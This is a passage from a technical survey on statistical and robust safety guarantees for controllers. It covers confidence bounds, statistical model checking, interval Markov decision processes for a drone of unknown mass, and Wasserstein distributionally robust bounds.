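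More data may not help if the proof has no margin. Suppose the safety limit and the true σ² are both 0.010. By definition, a valid 95% upper limit is at or above the true value at least 95% of the time. The drone therefore passes at most 5% of the time, however many measurements the engineer takes, and only when the upper limit is below the true value. If the true σ² were 0.009, about 520 displacements would give the drone an even chance of passing. If it were 0.0099, this would take about 54,000, so a margin ten times narrower needs about a hundred times as much data. The rotating particle in the previous section has no margin either, because its proof works only for noise strengths up to the true one.

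Guarantees over unlimited time can fail for a similar reason. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin tossed forever. The chance of ever getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and no finite run of tails can distinguish these cases. The analyst has to know in advance which events are possible, or at least how rare the rarest possible one can be.

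### Adding the two risks

Suppose a company will deploy a drone only if the robust bound computed from its data is at most p. It can then deploy the drone and see it fail in two ways. If the confidence set contains the true parameters, the robust bound applies to the real drone, which fails with probability at most p. If the set misses the true parameters, nothing limits the chance of failure, but this happens with probability at most β. So

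P(the company deploys the drone and it fails) ≤ p + β.

The argument assumes that the company fixed p, β and its method before seeing the data, and that, given θ, future gusts are independent of the gusts in the data.

For a one-in-a-million bound at 95% confidence, adding the 5% chance that the confidence set misses the true parameters gives a total of 0.050001, so the certificate does not support a one-in-a-million claim. The real risk may be much lower than this total, because a confidence set that misses the true parameters often misses them only slightly, but the certificate doesn't establish that.

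Safety engineers reached the same conclusion about expert judgement. In *Confidence* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright consider an expert who has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure is below y, but says nothing more. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and always fails if the expert is wrong, so the overall probability of failure is x + y − xy. The expert therefore needs 99.91% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain reasoned in roughly this way about its protection software. They could not agree that the evidence supported one failure in 10,000 demands, and settled for one in 1,000.

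A confidence level of 95% is often a poor choice. With the twenty displacements above, it gives a sum of 0.0184 + 0.05, or about 0.068. A level of 99.5% raises the bound to 0.027 but lowers the sum to 0.032. Even at 99.9999%, the upper limit on σ² is only 0.078, but this calculation assumes that the displacements are independent and follow a bell curve. Hardly anyone can be 99.9999% sure of that after twenty measurements, and β has to include this doubt too. Bishop and colleagues note that it is easy to compute how the amount of evidence affects confidence, while doubt about assumptions is harder to quantify and probably needs expert judgement. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accordingly treat probability as only one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, residual risks and a deliberate search for objections.

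The company counts β only once, however many times the drone flies. Over m flights, the probability that the company deploys the drone and sees at least one failure is at most mp + β. With a one-in-a-million bound (p = 10⁻⁶) at 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the statistical term β is larger than the proved term mp until the 50,000th flight. But a wrong estimate affects the whole fleet at once, so the failures may come together.

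A fairly short test can make a conservative estimate of failure probability much less pessimistic. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 5 demands in 10,000. Before any testing, the lowest failure probability the expert can safely claim is 0.0105. After fifty demands without a failure, the figure drops to 0.00057, because fifty successes make it very unlikely that the system nearly always fails. This result requires that the tests represent real use and that the testers notice every failure. Further testing never brings the figure below 0.0005 unless the expert adds another claim, such as that the system may have no faults.

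### Confidence and the particular bound

A confidence level of 95% means that, over many data sets, at least 95% of the intervals the method produces contain the true value. Once someone has computed an interval, the true value is either in it or not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for the mistake of reading 95% confidence as a 95% probability that this particular bound is right. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, people with long experience and substantial education also misread confidence intervals.

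A valid 95% confidence method can produce a report that is clearly wrong. Suppose a laboratory rolls a twenty-sided die and reports that σ² is zero if the die shows 1, and that σ² could be anything otherwise. The report is correct 95% of the time, so the method is valid. But anyone who has felt the wind knows that a report of zero is wrong.

Sensible methods have the same gap, and it matters most when someone screens many candidates. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 drone designs, and 990 of them are above the safety limit. A 95% test may pass up to 5% of the unsafe designs, or about 50, along with at most 10 safe ones. Most of the certified designs could then be unsafe, even though the test is valid. The p + β bound still holds, because it limits the probability that the developer deploys a given design and it fails, not the probability that a design fails given that it was deployed. A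 program that generates new designs until one passes makes the problem worse, unless it divides β among all its attempts. Calculating the probability that a particular bound is right requires a prior distribution, as a later section discusses.

### A million safe miles

Dalrymple and colleagues infer from a million safe miles that an autonomous car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. If the rate were exactly one per million miles, the car would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time, so the record supports the claim with only 63% confidence. It takes about three million safe miles to reach 95% confidence, and about 14 million to reach 99.9999%.

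*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what classical confidence of this kind means. If the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. Bounding the rate of deaths this way takes an impractical number of test miles. The research organisation RAND calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is at most about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reduces this to 69 million miles by adding an assessor's prior beliefs about the car. But the same beliefs can make the test longer. In an example with 43 deaths, the method that uses them requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

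All of these figures assume that each mile is an independent trial, but a car that drives the same quiet road every day mostly repeats one trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies assessors who doubt independence, and finds that their confidence in the car can approach certainty even when its record includes some failures. This can happen because occasional isolated failures are evidence that the miles test different things, whereas a perfect record may only mean that successes tend to repeat.

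### Errors that accumulate with each step

In the (1 − ε)ⁿ rule of Dalrymple and colleagues, introduced in the first section, ε is an upper bound on the world model's chance of being wrong at each of n steps. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the rule gives 0.37. A robot making ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes.

In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) define precisely what it means for a model that only predicts probabilities to be wrong at one step. They match states of one model with states of another that look the same to an observer. For every matched pair, and for any set of states that one model can enter next, the other must enter a matching state with a probability at most ε lower. The probabilities that the two models give to any event within k steps then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is never more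 than kε. Bian and Abate prove that no smaller bound works in general.

If one of the two models is the real world, the difference between them adds a third term to the risk bound. A proved bound of p becomes p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, plus any β for estimated parameters. With the numbers above, the third term is 0.63, so the total bound is at least 0.63 even if p is one in a million.

Bian and Abate show that under a similar-looking version of the condition from the literature, the error in the probability of reaching a state can grow to 1 in two steps, however small ε is. Their own condition has to hold in every state, so a low average error on test data is not enough, because a policy may spend much of its time in the states that the model describes badly.

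Showing from data that ε is small enough could take decades. To limit the extra term to one in a million over 10,000 steps, ε has to be at most one in ten billion. Even if an observer could tell at once whether a step had gone against the model, it would take 30 billion steps without an error to show with 95% confidence that ε is that small. At ten steps a second, that is about 95 years. Watching whole runs doesn't settle the question quickly either. Bian and Abate calculate how well an ideal observer could use one run to tell two models apart. For ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, the observer would guess correctly at most 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

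The error bound can be much smaller when runs are short on average. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) proves that the error in the probability of reaching a goal is at most ε times the expected number of steps before the run ends. If ε is 0.0001 and a robot may take up to 10,000 steps but takes 50 on average, this bound is 0.005, compared with 0.63 for a bound based on the 10,000-step maximum. The same result bounds the error in the probability of harm if the "goal" is a harmful state.

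### Statistical model checking

When a model is too large to analyse exactly, an engineer can use statistical model checking, which means simulating the model many times and counting the failures. Platzer (2011) warns that validation by simulation is generally unsound, though the probability of a wrong answer can sometimes be bounded. If the model is fully known, that probability comes only from the randomness of the simulation, and more computing time reduces it. If the model's parameters were also estimated, the engineer has to add that probability to the β from the real data, and β is usually much more expensive to reduce.

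Many statistical model checking tools do not, by default, guarantee the confidence level they report. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever that value is. They surveyed the tools' default methods for estimating probabilities. Five of eight tools used a provably sound method when the number of runs was fixed, but only two of ten did when the tool had to run until it reached a given precision.

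Unsound tools often rely on the normal approximation, which works badly for rare events. If no run fails, the standard formula gives a zero-width interval at zero, which implies that failure is impossible. In an example from Budde and colleagues, the average is determined by a very large outcome with a probability of about one in a thousand. With 500 runs, a nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because 500 runs miss that outcome about 61% of the time. Expected harm often has this form, because most of it may come from rare catastrophes.

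Sound methods need not be slow. Several tools use the Okamoto bound, which needs 18,445 runs to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend, needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision and confidence.

*SMC-ES* (2026) presents a way to produce control policies that its subtitle calls "formally verified". The check samples scenarios and looks for a failure. If it finds none, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability of failure is at most ε, under the distribution from which it drew the scenarios. The guarantee is sound, but it is a statistical claim about a model, which the word "verified" can obscure. In the simplest check of this kind, bounding the failure probability at one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure, the same as the number of safe miles needed for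 that bound per mile.

Unknown parameters add another layer of sampling. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) samples parameter values from a chosen distribution, estimates the result for each by simulation, and fits a simpler function to the estimates. The paper proves that the error margins of the simulation and the fit add together. But a guarantee from sampled parameters allows exceptions for a small fraction of the values, and the true value could be one of them. It is therefore weaker than a robust bound, which allows no exceptions.

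Kueffner and colleagues study models whose transition probabilities are unknown and must be estimated from samples of the system itself. The usual procedure is to collect some samples, compute a confidence interval for each probability, and collect more if the result is too imprecise. The most common mistake they found is using the full confidence level at every check, even though each check is another chance to be wrong. Six of the seven earlier methods they list do this, which invalidates their correctness proofs. They show that if someone keeps checking standard intervals forever, the true value can be certain to fall outside one of them at some point.

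Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated confidence, so the engineer can stop collecting data at any time. Several of these sequences use the same gambling argument as Platzer's proof rule. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against a candidate value of the unknown probability, at odds that would be fair if the candidate were true. If it is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty. If the gambler reaches £20, the engineer can therefore reject the candidate with 95% confidence, however often anyone looked at the results.

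The betting method also works for the autonomous car. A gambler who starts with £1 and bets everything on each mile being safe, at odds that are fair for a failure rate of one in a million, reaches £20 after about three million safe miles. The earlier figure therefore still holds if the developer checks the record every day, provided the first failure ends the bet. In experiments by Kueffner and colleagues, their tool needed on average about one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best.

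## A drone of unknown mass and probability intervals

An engineer who doesn't know a probability exactly can give the model a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose a robot has to take ten steps, and its chance of failing at each step is between 0.01 and 0.03. Its chance of failing somewhere in the ten steps is then between 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096 and 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.263. The midpoint, 0.02 per step, gives 0.183, which would meet a safety limit of 0.2. The range would not meet that limit, because the chance of failing could be as high as 0.263.

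A model with ranges like this is an interval Markov decision process, or interval MDP. It has finitely many states, and in each one a controller picks from finitely many actions. For each action, the model gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of reaching each next state, whereas an ordinary MDP gives the exact probability. An interval MDP therefore represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within the limits and add up to one. Robust MDPs generalize this by allowing the set of permitted distributions to have any shape. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, these are world models that return a set of distributions for each state and action.

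Such a set is epistemic only if more data would narrow it. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that whether it would is a further assumption about the situation.

### Robust value iteration

The worst case is harder to find when an action has several possible outcomes, because the probabilities have to add up to one and cannot all be at their worst limits. Robust value iteration finds it by working backwards from the end. Let Vₙ(s) be the guaranteed probability of reaching a goal from state s within n steps. With no steps left, it is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Each further step uses the formula

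Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′) Vₙ(s′),

where P ranges over the distributions that the intervals allow for state s and action a. In words, the algorithm finds the lowest average value that each action can lead to, then picks the action for which this lowest average is highest.

For intervals, sorting solves the inner problem. Suppose a robot can take a short cut with three possible outcomes:

| Next state | Value | Interval | Worst case |
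|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Detour | 0.6 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.65 |

Every probability starts at its lower limit. These limits add up to 0.71, which leaves 0.29 to distribute, starting with the least valuable state. The crash gets 0.04, which raises it to its upper limit. The detour gets 0.20, and the goal gets the remaining 0.05. The average value is then 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.83. The goal's probability cannot fall to its lower limit of 0.60, because the other two probabilities add up to at most 0.35.

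If the robot also has a well-measured route that succeeds with probability 0.85, the robust controller takes that route. An engineer who used the single estimates 0.03, 0.20 and 0.77 would calculate 0.89 for the shortcut and choose it instead.

The same method bounds the probability of harm if one looks for the highest average instead of the lowest. For a fixed controller, a table with one non-negative number per state gives valid upper bounds on the probability of ever reaching a harmful state if the number is at least 1 in every harmful state and, in every other state, at least as large as the highest average the intervals allow for the number after the next step. This follows from the gambling argument behind Platzer's proof rule, with the table in place of the function f. A proof checker can verify both conditions, so the software that produced the table need not be trusted.

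### The price of separate choices

Robust value iteration treats each state-action pair separately, as if an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, chose the worst permitted distribution for each one. This is exact only if the choice for one pair doesn't restrict the choice for another, an assumption called rectangularity. An unknown mass violates this assumption because the drone has the same mass in every state and under every action.

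Suppose five steps in the ten-step example are climbs, which are riskier for a heavy drone, and five are hovers in gusts, which are riskier for a light one. As the mass increases from its lowest to its highest value, the chance of failure rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.03 for each climb and falls steadily from 0.03 to 0.01 for each hover. The overall chance of failure is then about 0.183 whatever the mass is. The rectangular bound of 0.263 is valid but more than 40% too high, because it combines a heavy drone on the climbs with a light one in the gusts.

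Rectangularity also loosens the bound for the coin in the first section, whose probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An interval MDP needs separate states for "after heads" and "after tails" to track whether two tosses differ. Rectangularity allows the probability of heads to be 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, so the tosses can differ with probability 0.6. If both tosses had the same fixed probability of heads, they would differ with probability at most 0.5.

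Dropping rectangularity makes the calculation much harder. Suilen and colleagues report that finding the worst case for a given controller takes polynomial time if the set is convex and rectangular, but is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always works. A compromise is to let nature choose separately in each state but not for each action. The answer then depends on whether nature can see the controller's latest action before choosing. In a small example in their survey, this changes the guaranteed reward from 75 to 55.

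Another option is to list a few possible masses and give each its own Markov decision process, with the true one fixed from the start. This keeps the mass constant, but the best controller may need to remember the whole flight, because the drone's response to earlier commands is evidence about its mass. The list also leaves out the masses in between.

### From a drone to a grid of regions

A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao et al., 2022) shows how to turn such a system into an interval MDP when it has random noise and unknown parameters. In the paper's main example, the wind is random and the drone's mass m is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather data can be used to estimate how likely different gusts are, but nothing indicates which masses are more likely, so the paper gives the mass no distribution.

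The drone moves along a line. At each time step of length τ, its position p and velocity v change according to

p′ = p + τv + (τ²/2m)u + noise

v′ = (1 − 0.1τ/m)v + (τ/m)u + noise

where u is the force that the controller applies, between −5 and 5. The task is to reach a position of at least 8 within twelve steps while keeping the speed below 10. The mass enters only through 1/m, and the equations are linear in it. Every permitted mass therefore corresponds to a weighted average of the equations for the two extreme masses, which makes the set of possible outcomes easy to compute.

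Badings and colleagues divide the plane of positions and velocities into a grid of 24 by 20 regions. Each of the 480 regions becomes one state, and one more state stands for everything outside the grid. Each action consists of steering the drone toward a particular target set in the plane. The controller may use an action in a region only if, from every point in that region, some permitted force would bring a drone of exactly 1 kg to the target in still air.

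The real drone will usually miss. If drag is negligible, a force of 1 newton applied for one second changes the speed of a 1 kg drone by 1 m/s, a 0.75 kg drone by 1.33 m/s, and a 1.25 kg drone by 0.80 m/s. Badings and colleagues compute a set that contains every error the unknown mass could cause, from any starting point in the region and for any permitted force. They then shift this set by a sampled gust and enclose the result in a box. If that gust blows, the drone ends up somewhere in the box, whatever its mass.

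This treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Each gust has a probability and produces one box of possible points, but the points within a box have no probabilities.

### Counting boxes

For a given action and possible next region, the drone certainly lands in the region if a box lies entirely inside it, and may land there if the box only partly overlaps it. So the probability of landing in the region is at least the probability that a random box lies inside it, and at most the probability that a random box touches it.

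Suppose that out of 20,000 boxes, 15,000 (0.75) lie entirely inside the region and 17,000 (0.85) at least touch it. The gap between the two fractions comes from the unknown mass and the size of the target. Weighing the drone would close it but more wind data would not, as in Young's example of uncertainty that only a different source of data can reduce.

The fractions are only estimates, however, because they come from a finite sample of gusts. For the lower limit, Badings and colleagues use the scenario approach, a body of theorems about optimisation problems with randomly sampled constraints. They look for the smallest scaled copy of the region that contains all the boxes counted as inside. The theorem they apply limits the chance that a new random box would stick out of this copy. If R of N boxes lie inside, the lower limit p is the solution of

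β/N = Σᵢ C(N, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pᴺ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to N − R.

The right-hand side is the probability of getting at least R boxes inside if each had probability p of being inside. The lower limit is the value of p at which this probability equals β/N. β is divided by N because R is not known before the samples are taken.

For the upper limit they use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its true mean. If R̃ boxes touch the region, the upper limit is

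R̃/N + √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

or 1 if that is smaller. Each limit is correct with confidence at least 1 − β, so the interval is correct with confidence at least 1 − 2β.

A safety guarantee requires every interval to be correct. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances. With L regions, M actions and an interval for each pair, the whole model is correct with confidence at least 1 − 2βLM. When it is correct, robust value iteration gives a lower bound on the continuous drone's probability of success at every mass in the range.

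### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the drone model has one action for each of its 480 regions and an overall error budget of 1%. There are 480 × 480 = 230,400 intervals, each with two limits, so β is about 2 in 100 million. With 20,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.021 to every upper limit. In the example above, the interval widens from 0.75–0.85 to about 0.728–0.871.

Because the error budget β appears only inside a logarithm, cutting it from 1% to one in a million raises the addition only from 0.021 to 0.026. This cut matters because the error budget adds to the proved risk, as the previous section explained. But reducing the addition to 0.001 would take almost nine million samples.

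Hoeffding's inequality is also a poor choice for rare events, because it adds the same margin whether 17,000 boxes touch a region or none do. If no box touches an obstacle, the upper limit on the probability of hitting it is still 0.021, unless the lower limits of the other outcomes force it lower. At that rate, the chance of a collision within twelve steps could be as high as 22%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend for simulations, would give an upper limit of about 0.0009 from the same data, or about 1% over twelve steps.

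The count of intervals also seems too low. Badings and colleagues argue that LM intervals are enough because an action has the same outcome from every region where the controller can use it. But the error caused by the unknown mass depends on the drone's speed, so the size of the boxes depends on the starting region. Counting every combination of starting region, action and next region gives up to 480³, or about 111 million, intervals. This raises the addition only from 0.021 to 0.024, again because it depends on the logarithm of the count.

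The confidence level covers only errors from sampling the wind, not the possibility that the mass is outside its range or that the equations are wrong. The theorem also assumes that gusts at different steps are independent and come from the same distribution as the samples, which a steady breeze would violate. To handle some of these cases, Badings and colleagues add a disturbance that can take any value in a stated bounded set at each step. An engineer could use it for a breeze of unknown strength, but the boxes would be larger.

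### Tests on a drone, a building and a patient

To test the method, Badings and colleagues compared it with a version that assumes the mass is exactly 1 kg. Both versions produce a controller and, for each starting state, a guaranteed minimum probability of success. The researchers then simulated the controllers with different true masses to check whether they succeeded at least as often as guaranteed. The robust controller met its guarantee from every starting state across the whole range of masses. The controller that ignored the uncertainty fell short of its guarantee from 6% of starting states when the mass was at the edge of the range. In simulated flights at 0.75 kg, it also left the permitted range of speeds, while the robust controller reached the goal.

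The noise in this test is almost zero, to isolate the effect of the mass. The result is therefore good evidence that the boxes deal with an unknown mass, but little evidence of how well the method copes with strong wind and an unknown mass together. "Safe" here means only that the guarantee on the success probability held, so a controller with a guaranteed minimum of zero always counts as safe.

The robust controllers also stayed safe for masses well outside the stated range. This is reassuring if the range is slightly wrong, but it suggests that the bounds are pessimistic. One likely reason is that each box allows for every force the drone could apply, so a small force gets a box as large as the maximum force does. The boxes also allow the mass to change at every step.

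The building test included both noise and an unknown parameter, the exact power of each radiator. Badings and colleagues give the uncertainty in that power as ±10% in the main text and ±20% in the appendix. The controller had to keep five rooms within 2.5 °C of 21 °C for five hours. Each room has an air temperature and a radiator temperature, so the model has ten dimensions. Even with 15 divisions in each dimension, a grid would have more than 500 billion regions.

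They avoided this by modelling one room at a time and treating heat from its neighbours as a bounded disturbance. While every room stays within the permitted range, two rooms can differ by at most 5 °C, which limits the heat flow between them. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of rooms. Without this step, even two rooms on the coarsest grid exhausted the computer's memory. The guarantee for each room depends on the others staying in range. If the probability that any given room is the first to leave the range is at most p, the probability that any of the five leaves is at most 5p.

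Finer grids gave better guarantees but much larger models. The coarsest grid had 378 states and about 100,000 transitions, and took under 6 seconds. The finest had 7,003 states and 82 million transitions, and took 8 minutes. When the radiator power was known exactly, the finest grid needed 52 million transitions and 5 minutes, so allowing for the uncertainty increased both by somewhat more than half.

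A third test controlled the dose of an anaesthetic, where three parameters could differ from their usual values by up to 10%. The method found controllers for most starting conditions, but not when one of the three modelled parts of the body already contained too much of the drug. Such a failure is informative, but it may mean either that no safe controller exists or that the model is too pessimistic for the method to find one.

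### Solvers and when they stop

The drone task ends after twelve steps, so robust value iteration gives its answer after twelve rounds. For the probability that harm ever happens, the values only approach the answer, so the software needs a stopping rule. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving normal operation at each step, and is then equally likely to crash or to shut down safely. It will eventually crash with probability 1/2. A solver that starts from zero calculates a crash probability of one in two million in the first round. If it is set to stop once no value changes by more than one in a million, it stops there and reports one in two million instead of 1/2.

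Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, report that two existing tools for interval MDPs use unsound stopping rules. The tools are PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models that Badings and colleagues also used, and IntervalMDP.jl, which Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) designed to run fast on graphics processors. Meggendorfer and colleagues compute an upper and a lower bound at the same time and stop when the two are close enough, so the answer has a known precision. Their solver was slower than PRISM on a model with 217,155 states, taking 88 seconds against 40, but faster on one with 46,878 states, taking 78 seconds against 111. It can solve some models with a million states in under a minute.

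Their main algorithm requires a known set of possible next states, although the probabilities of those states may be uncertain. Intervals from data do not always determine that set. When no box lies inside a region but some touch it, the interval's lower limit is zero, so the drone may or may not be able to land there. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also keeps both a lower and an upper value for each state, and applies the idea to more complex specifications, such as visiting several places in a given order.

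Three papers in 2026 set limits on how fast the computation needed to solve a model grows with the model's size. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the model, regardless of how many digits the numbers have. In January, *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for sets in which every probability may differ from its estimate by up to the same amount. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and Chatterjee, 2026) added sets that limit the total difference across all outcomes. In October, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) extended the result to intervals of any width and to Wasserstein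 sets, which the next section covers.

These results are for a fixed discount factor, which gives later events less weight. Discounting suits many economic problems better than it suits safety. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 1,000 has less than one twenty-thousandth of the weight of an immediate crash, but a bound on the probability of harm has to count both equally.

### Leaving the controller a choice

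Most synthesis methods return one action for each state. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) instead looks for the largest number of actions that can stay available without breaking the guarantee. A learned controller could then choose among them, with the permitted set acting as a safety filter.

In their small example, a robot can use a fast action that may reach the goal at once or a medium one that it has to apply twice. It must succeed with a probability of at least 0.65. If every probability in the model may be wrong by up to 0.1, only the fast action is allowed, but if the error is at most 0.05, both are. Better knowledge therefore gives the controller more actions to choose from as well as a better bound.

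The number of states is a poor guide to how long a model takes to solve. Huynh and colleagues solved a model with 113,036 states in about 3 seconds, but one with 567 states took 43 minutes with one formulation of the problem and 67 minutes with the other. The smaller model has many more combinations of actions to consider, since almost every state has a choice between actions.

### Unknown equations and more dimensions

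Badings and colleagues assume that the equations are linear and that someone can sample the wind separately from the drone's other motion. The second assumption is awkward because a flight recorder shows where the drone went but not how much of the movement was due to wind. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) removes both assumptions. Its method needs only records of a state, a command and the next state, plus a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a small change in the state or command can alter what happens next. It also uses Clopper–Pearson intervals instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

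The guarantee now depends on the Lipschitz constant instead of the equations and the range of masses. If the constant is too small, the boxes are too small and the guarantee fails. Nazeri and colleagues point to methods for estimating the constant from observations, but these need further assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves.

The number of dimensions remains the main obstacle. A full model of a drone has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Dividing each dimension into twenty would give about four quadrillion regions, far more than the million or so states that the fastest solvers handle. *IMPaCT* (2024), a tool that builds interval models on many processors, includes a case with 14 dimensions, but a grid of a million regions in 14 dimensions has fewer than three divisions per dimension on average. A grid that coarse can give useful bounds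 only if the task needs little detail.

Researchers are now trying to store the same information more compactly. With four dimensions and twenty divisions in each, an ordinary interval model may need 160,000 intervals for each region and action, one for every possible next region. A model that treats each dimension separately needs only 80. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) does this for systems with known equations. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) does it from data. With fewer intervals, each one also gets a larger share of the error budget. In tests on systems with up to four dimensions, the data-driven method used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval model and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points.

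This shortcut requires the noise in each dimension to be independent of the noise in the others. A gust that both pushes a drone sideways and tilts it breaks this assumption, so the bound may be wrong. A change of coordinates can sometimes restore independence.

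## Noise of unknown distribution and distributionally robust bounds

An engineer who knows a drone's mass and equations of motion exactly may still know little about the wind. A few dozen recorded gusts are too few to show whether their distribution is a bell curve, has two peaks or has a long tail. The confidence limit for the hovering drone relied on a bell curve. A distributionally robust bound holds for every distribution in an ambiguity set, which usually contains all distributions close to the recorded data, so it needs no assumption about shape.

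### The cost of moving probability

A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance. Think of a distribution as a heap of sand with a total weight of 1. Turning one heap into another means moving sand, and each move costs its weight times the distance. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the cost of the cheapest plan. The general definition, for order p, is

W_p(μ, ν) = ( min_κ ∫ d(w, w′)ᵖ κ(dw, dw′) )^(1/p),

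where d is the distance between two outcomes and κ ranges over the plans for turning μ into ν. Order 2 squares the distances, so long moves become relatively expensive.

The recorded gusts define an empirical distribution, which gives each of the N records a probability of 1/N. The ambiguity set is a ball containing every distribution within a distance θ, the radius, of the empirical one. The chance of harm it allows depends on the order of the distance as well as the radius. Suppose every recorded gust lies 0.5 from the nearest gust that would cause harm. With order 1, moving a probability m into the unsafe region changes the distribution by a distance of 0.5m, so a radius of 0.01 allows a 2% chance of harm, although no recorded gust would cause any. With order 2, the distance is the square root of 0.25m, so the same radius allows only a 0.04% chance.

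Other ambiguity sets treat unrecorded gusts differently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome and does not account for the distance between outcomes. The usual Kullback–Leibler ball around the recorded data contains only distributions over the recorded gusts, so a gust slightly stronger than those has probability zero. A set defined by the mean and variance allows new gusts but uses no other information from the data.

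The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but a technique called duality reduces the search for the worst one to a search for a single number λ. Let h(w) be 1 if gust w causes harm and 0 if it doesn't, and let ŵᵢ be the recorded gusts. For every λ ≥ 0 and every distribution in the ball,

P(harm) ≤ λθᵖ + (1/N) Σᵢ max_w [h(w) − λ d(w, ŵᵢ)ᵖ].

Here λ is a penalty on an imaginary adversary, who gains 1 for each unit of probability moved into the unsafe region and loses λ for each unit of transport cost. The sum is the adversary's largest possible net gain, and λθᵖ is the largest possible total penalty. In the example, λ = 1 gives a bound of 0.51, λ = 3 gives 0.03, and λ = 2 gives 0.02, the exact worst case. Since every λ gives a valid bound, a proof checker can verify the bound without assuming that the program that found λ is correct.

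### A game against the wind

A drone meets many gusts, so the worst case has to cover a whole flight. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game of T steps. At each step, the controller sees the state x and chooses an input u. An adversary who sees both then picks any distribution in the ball, and the disturbance w is drawn from it. The system then moves to f(x, u, w).

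Robust value iteration solves this game, with the ball in place of probability intervals. For a state x in the safe region, the guaranteed probability of staying safe from step t to the end is

V_t(x) = max_u min_μ E_μ[V_{t+1}(f(x, u, w))].

Chen and colleagues prove that V₀ is the highest probability any controller can guarantee, and that the same approach works for reaching a target safely. The dual form gives the inner minimum, which is the average over the recorded gusts at radius zero and the result for the worst gust at a very large radius. The radius therefore determines where the bound falls between trusting the data completely and the nondeterministic analysis that Platzer finds too pessimistic.

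The adversary in this game can change the distribution at every step, whereas the real distribution may be unknown but fixed. Suppose a drone passes a wall on its east side at the first step and a wall on its west side at the second, and every recorded gust is 0.5 short of causing either collision. With the ball of radius 0.01, the strong east and west gusts can have a combined probability of at most 2% under a fixed distribution, so the chance of a collision is at most 2%. An adversary who can change the distribution can put the full 2% on the dangerous gust at each step, which raises the chance of a collision to 3.96%. With fifty steps and a different dangerous gust at each, the maximum would be 2% for a fixed distribution and 64% for a changing one. If the same gust were dangerous at every step, a fixed distribution could reach 64% too.

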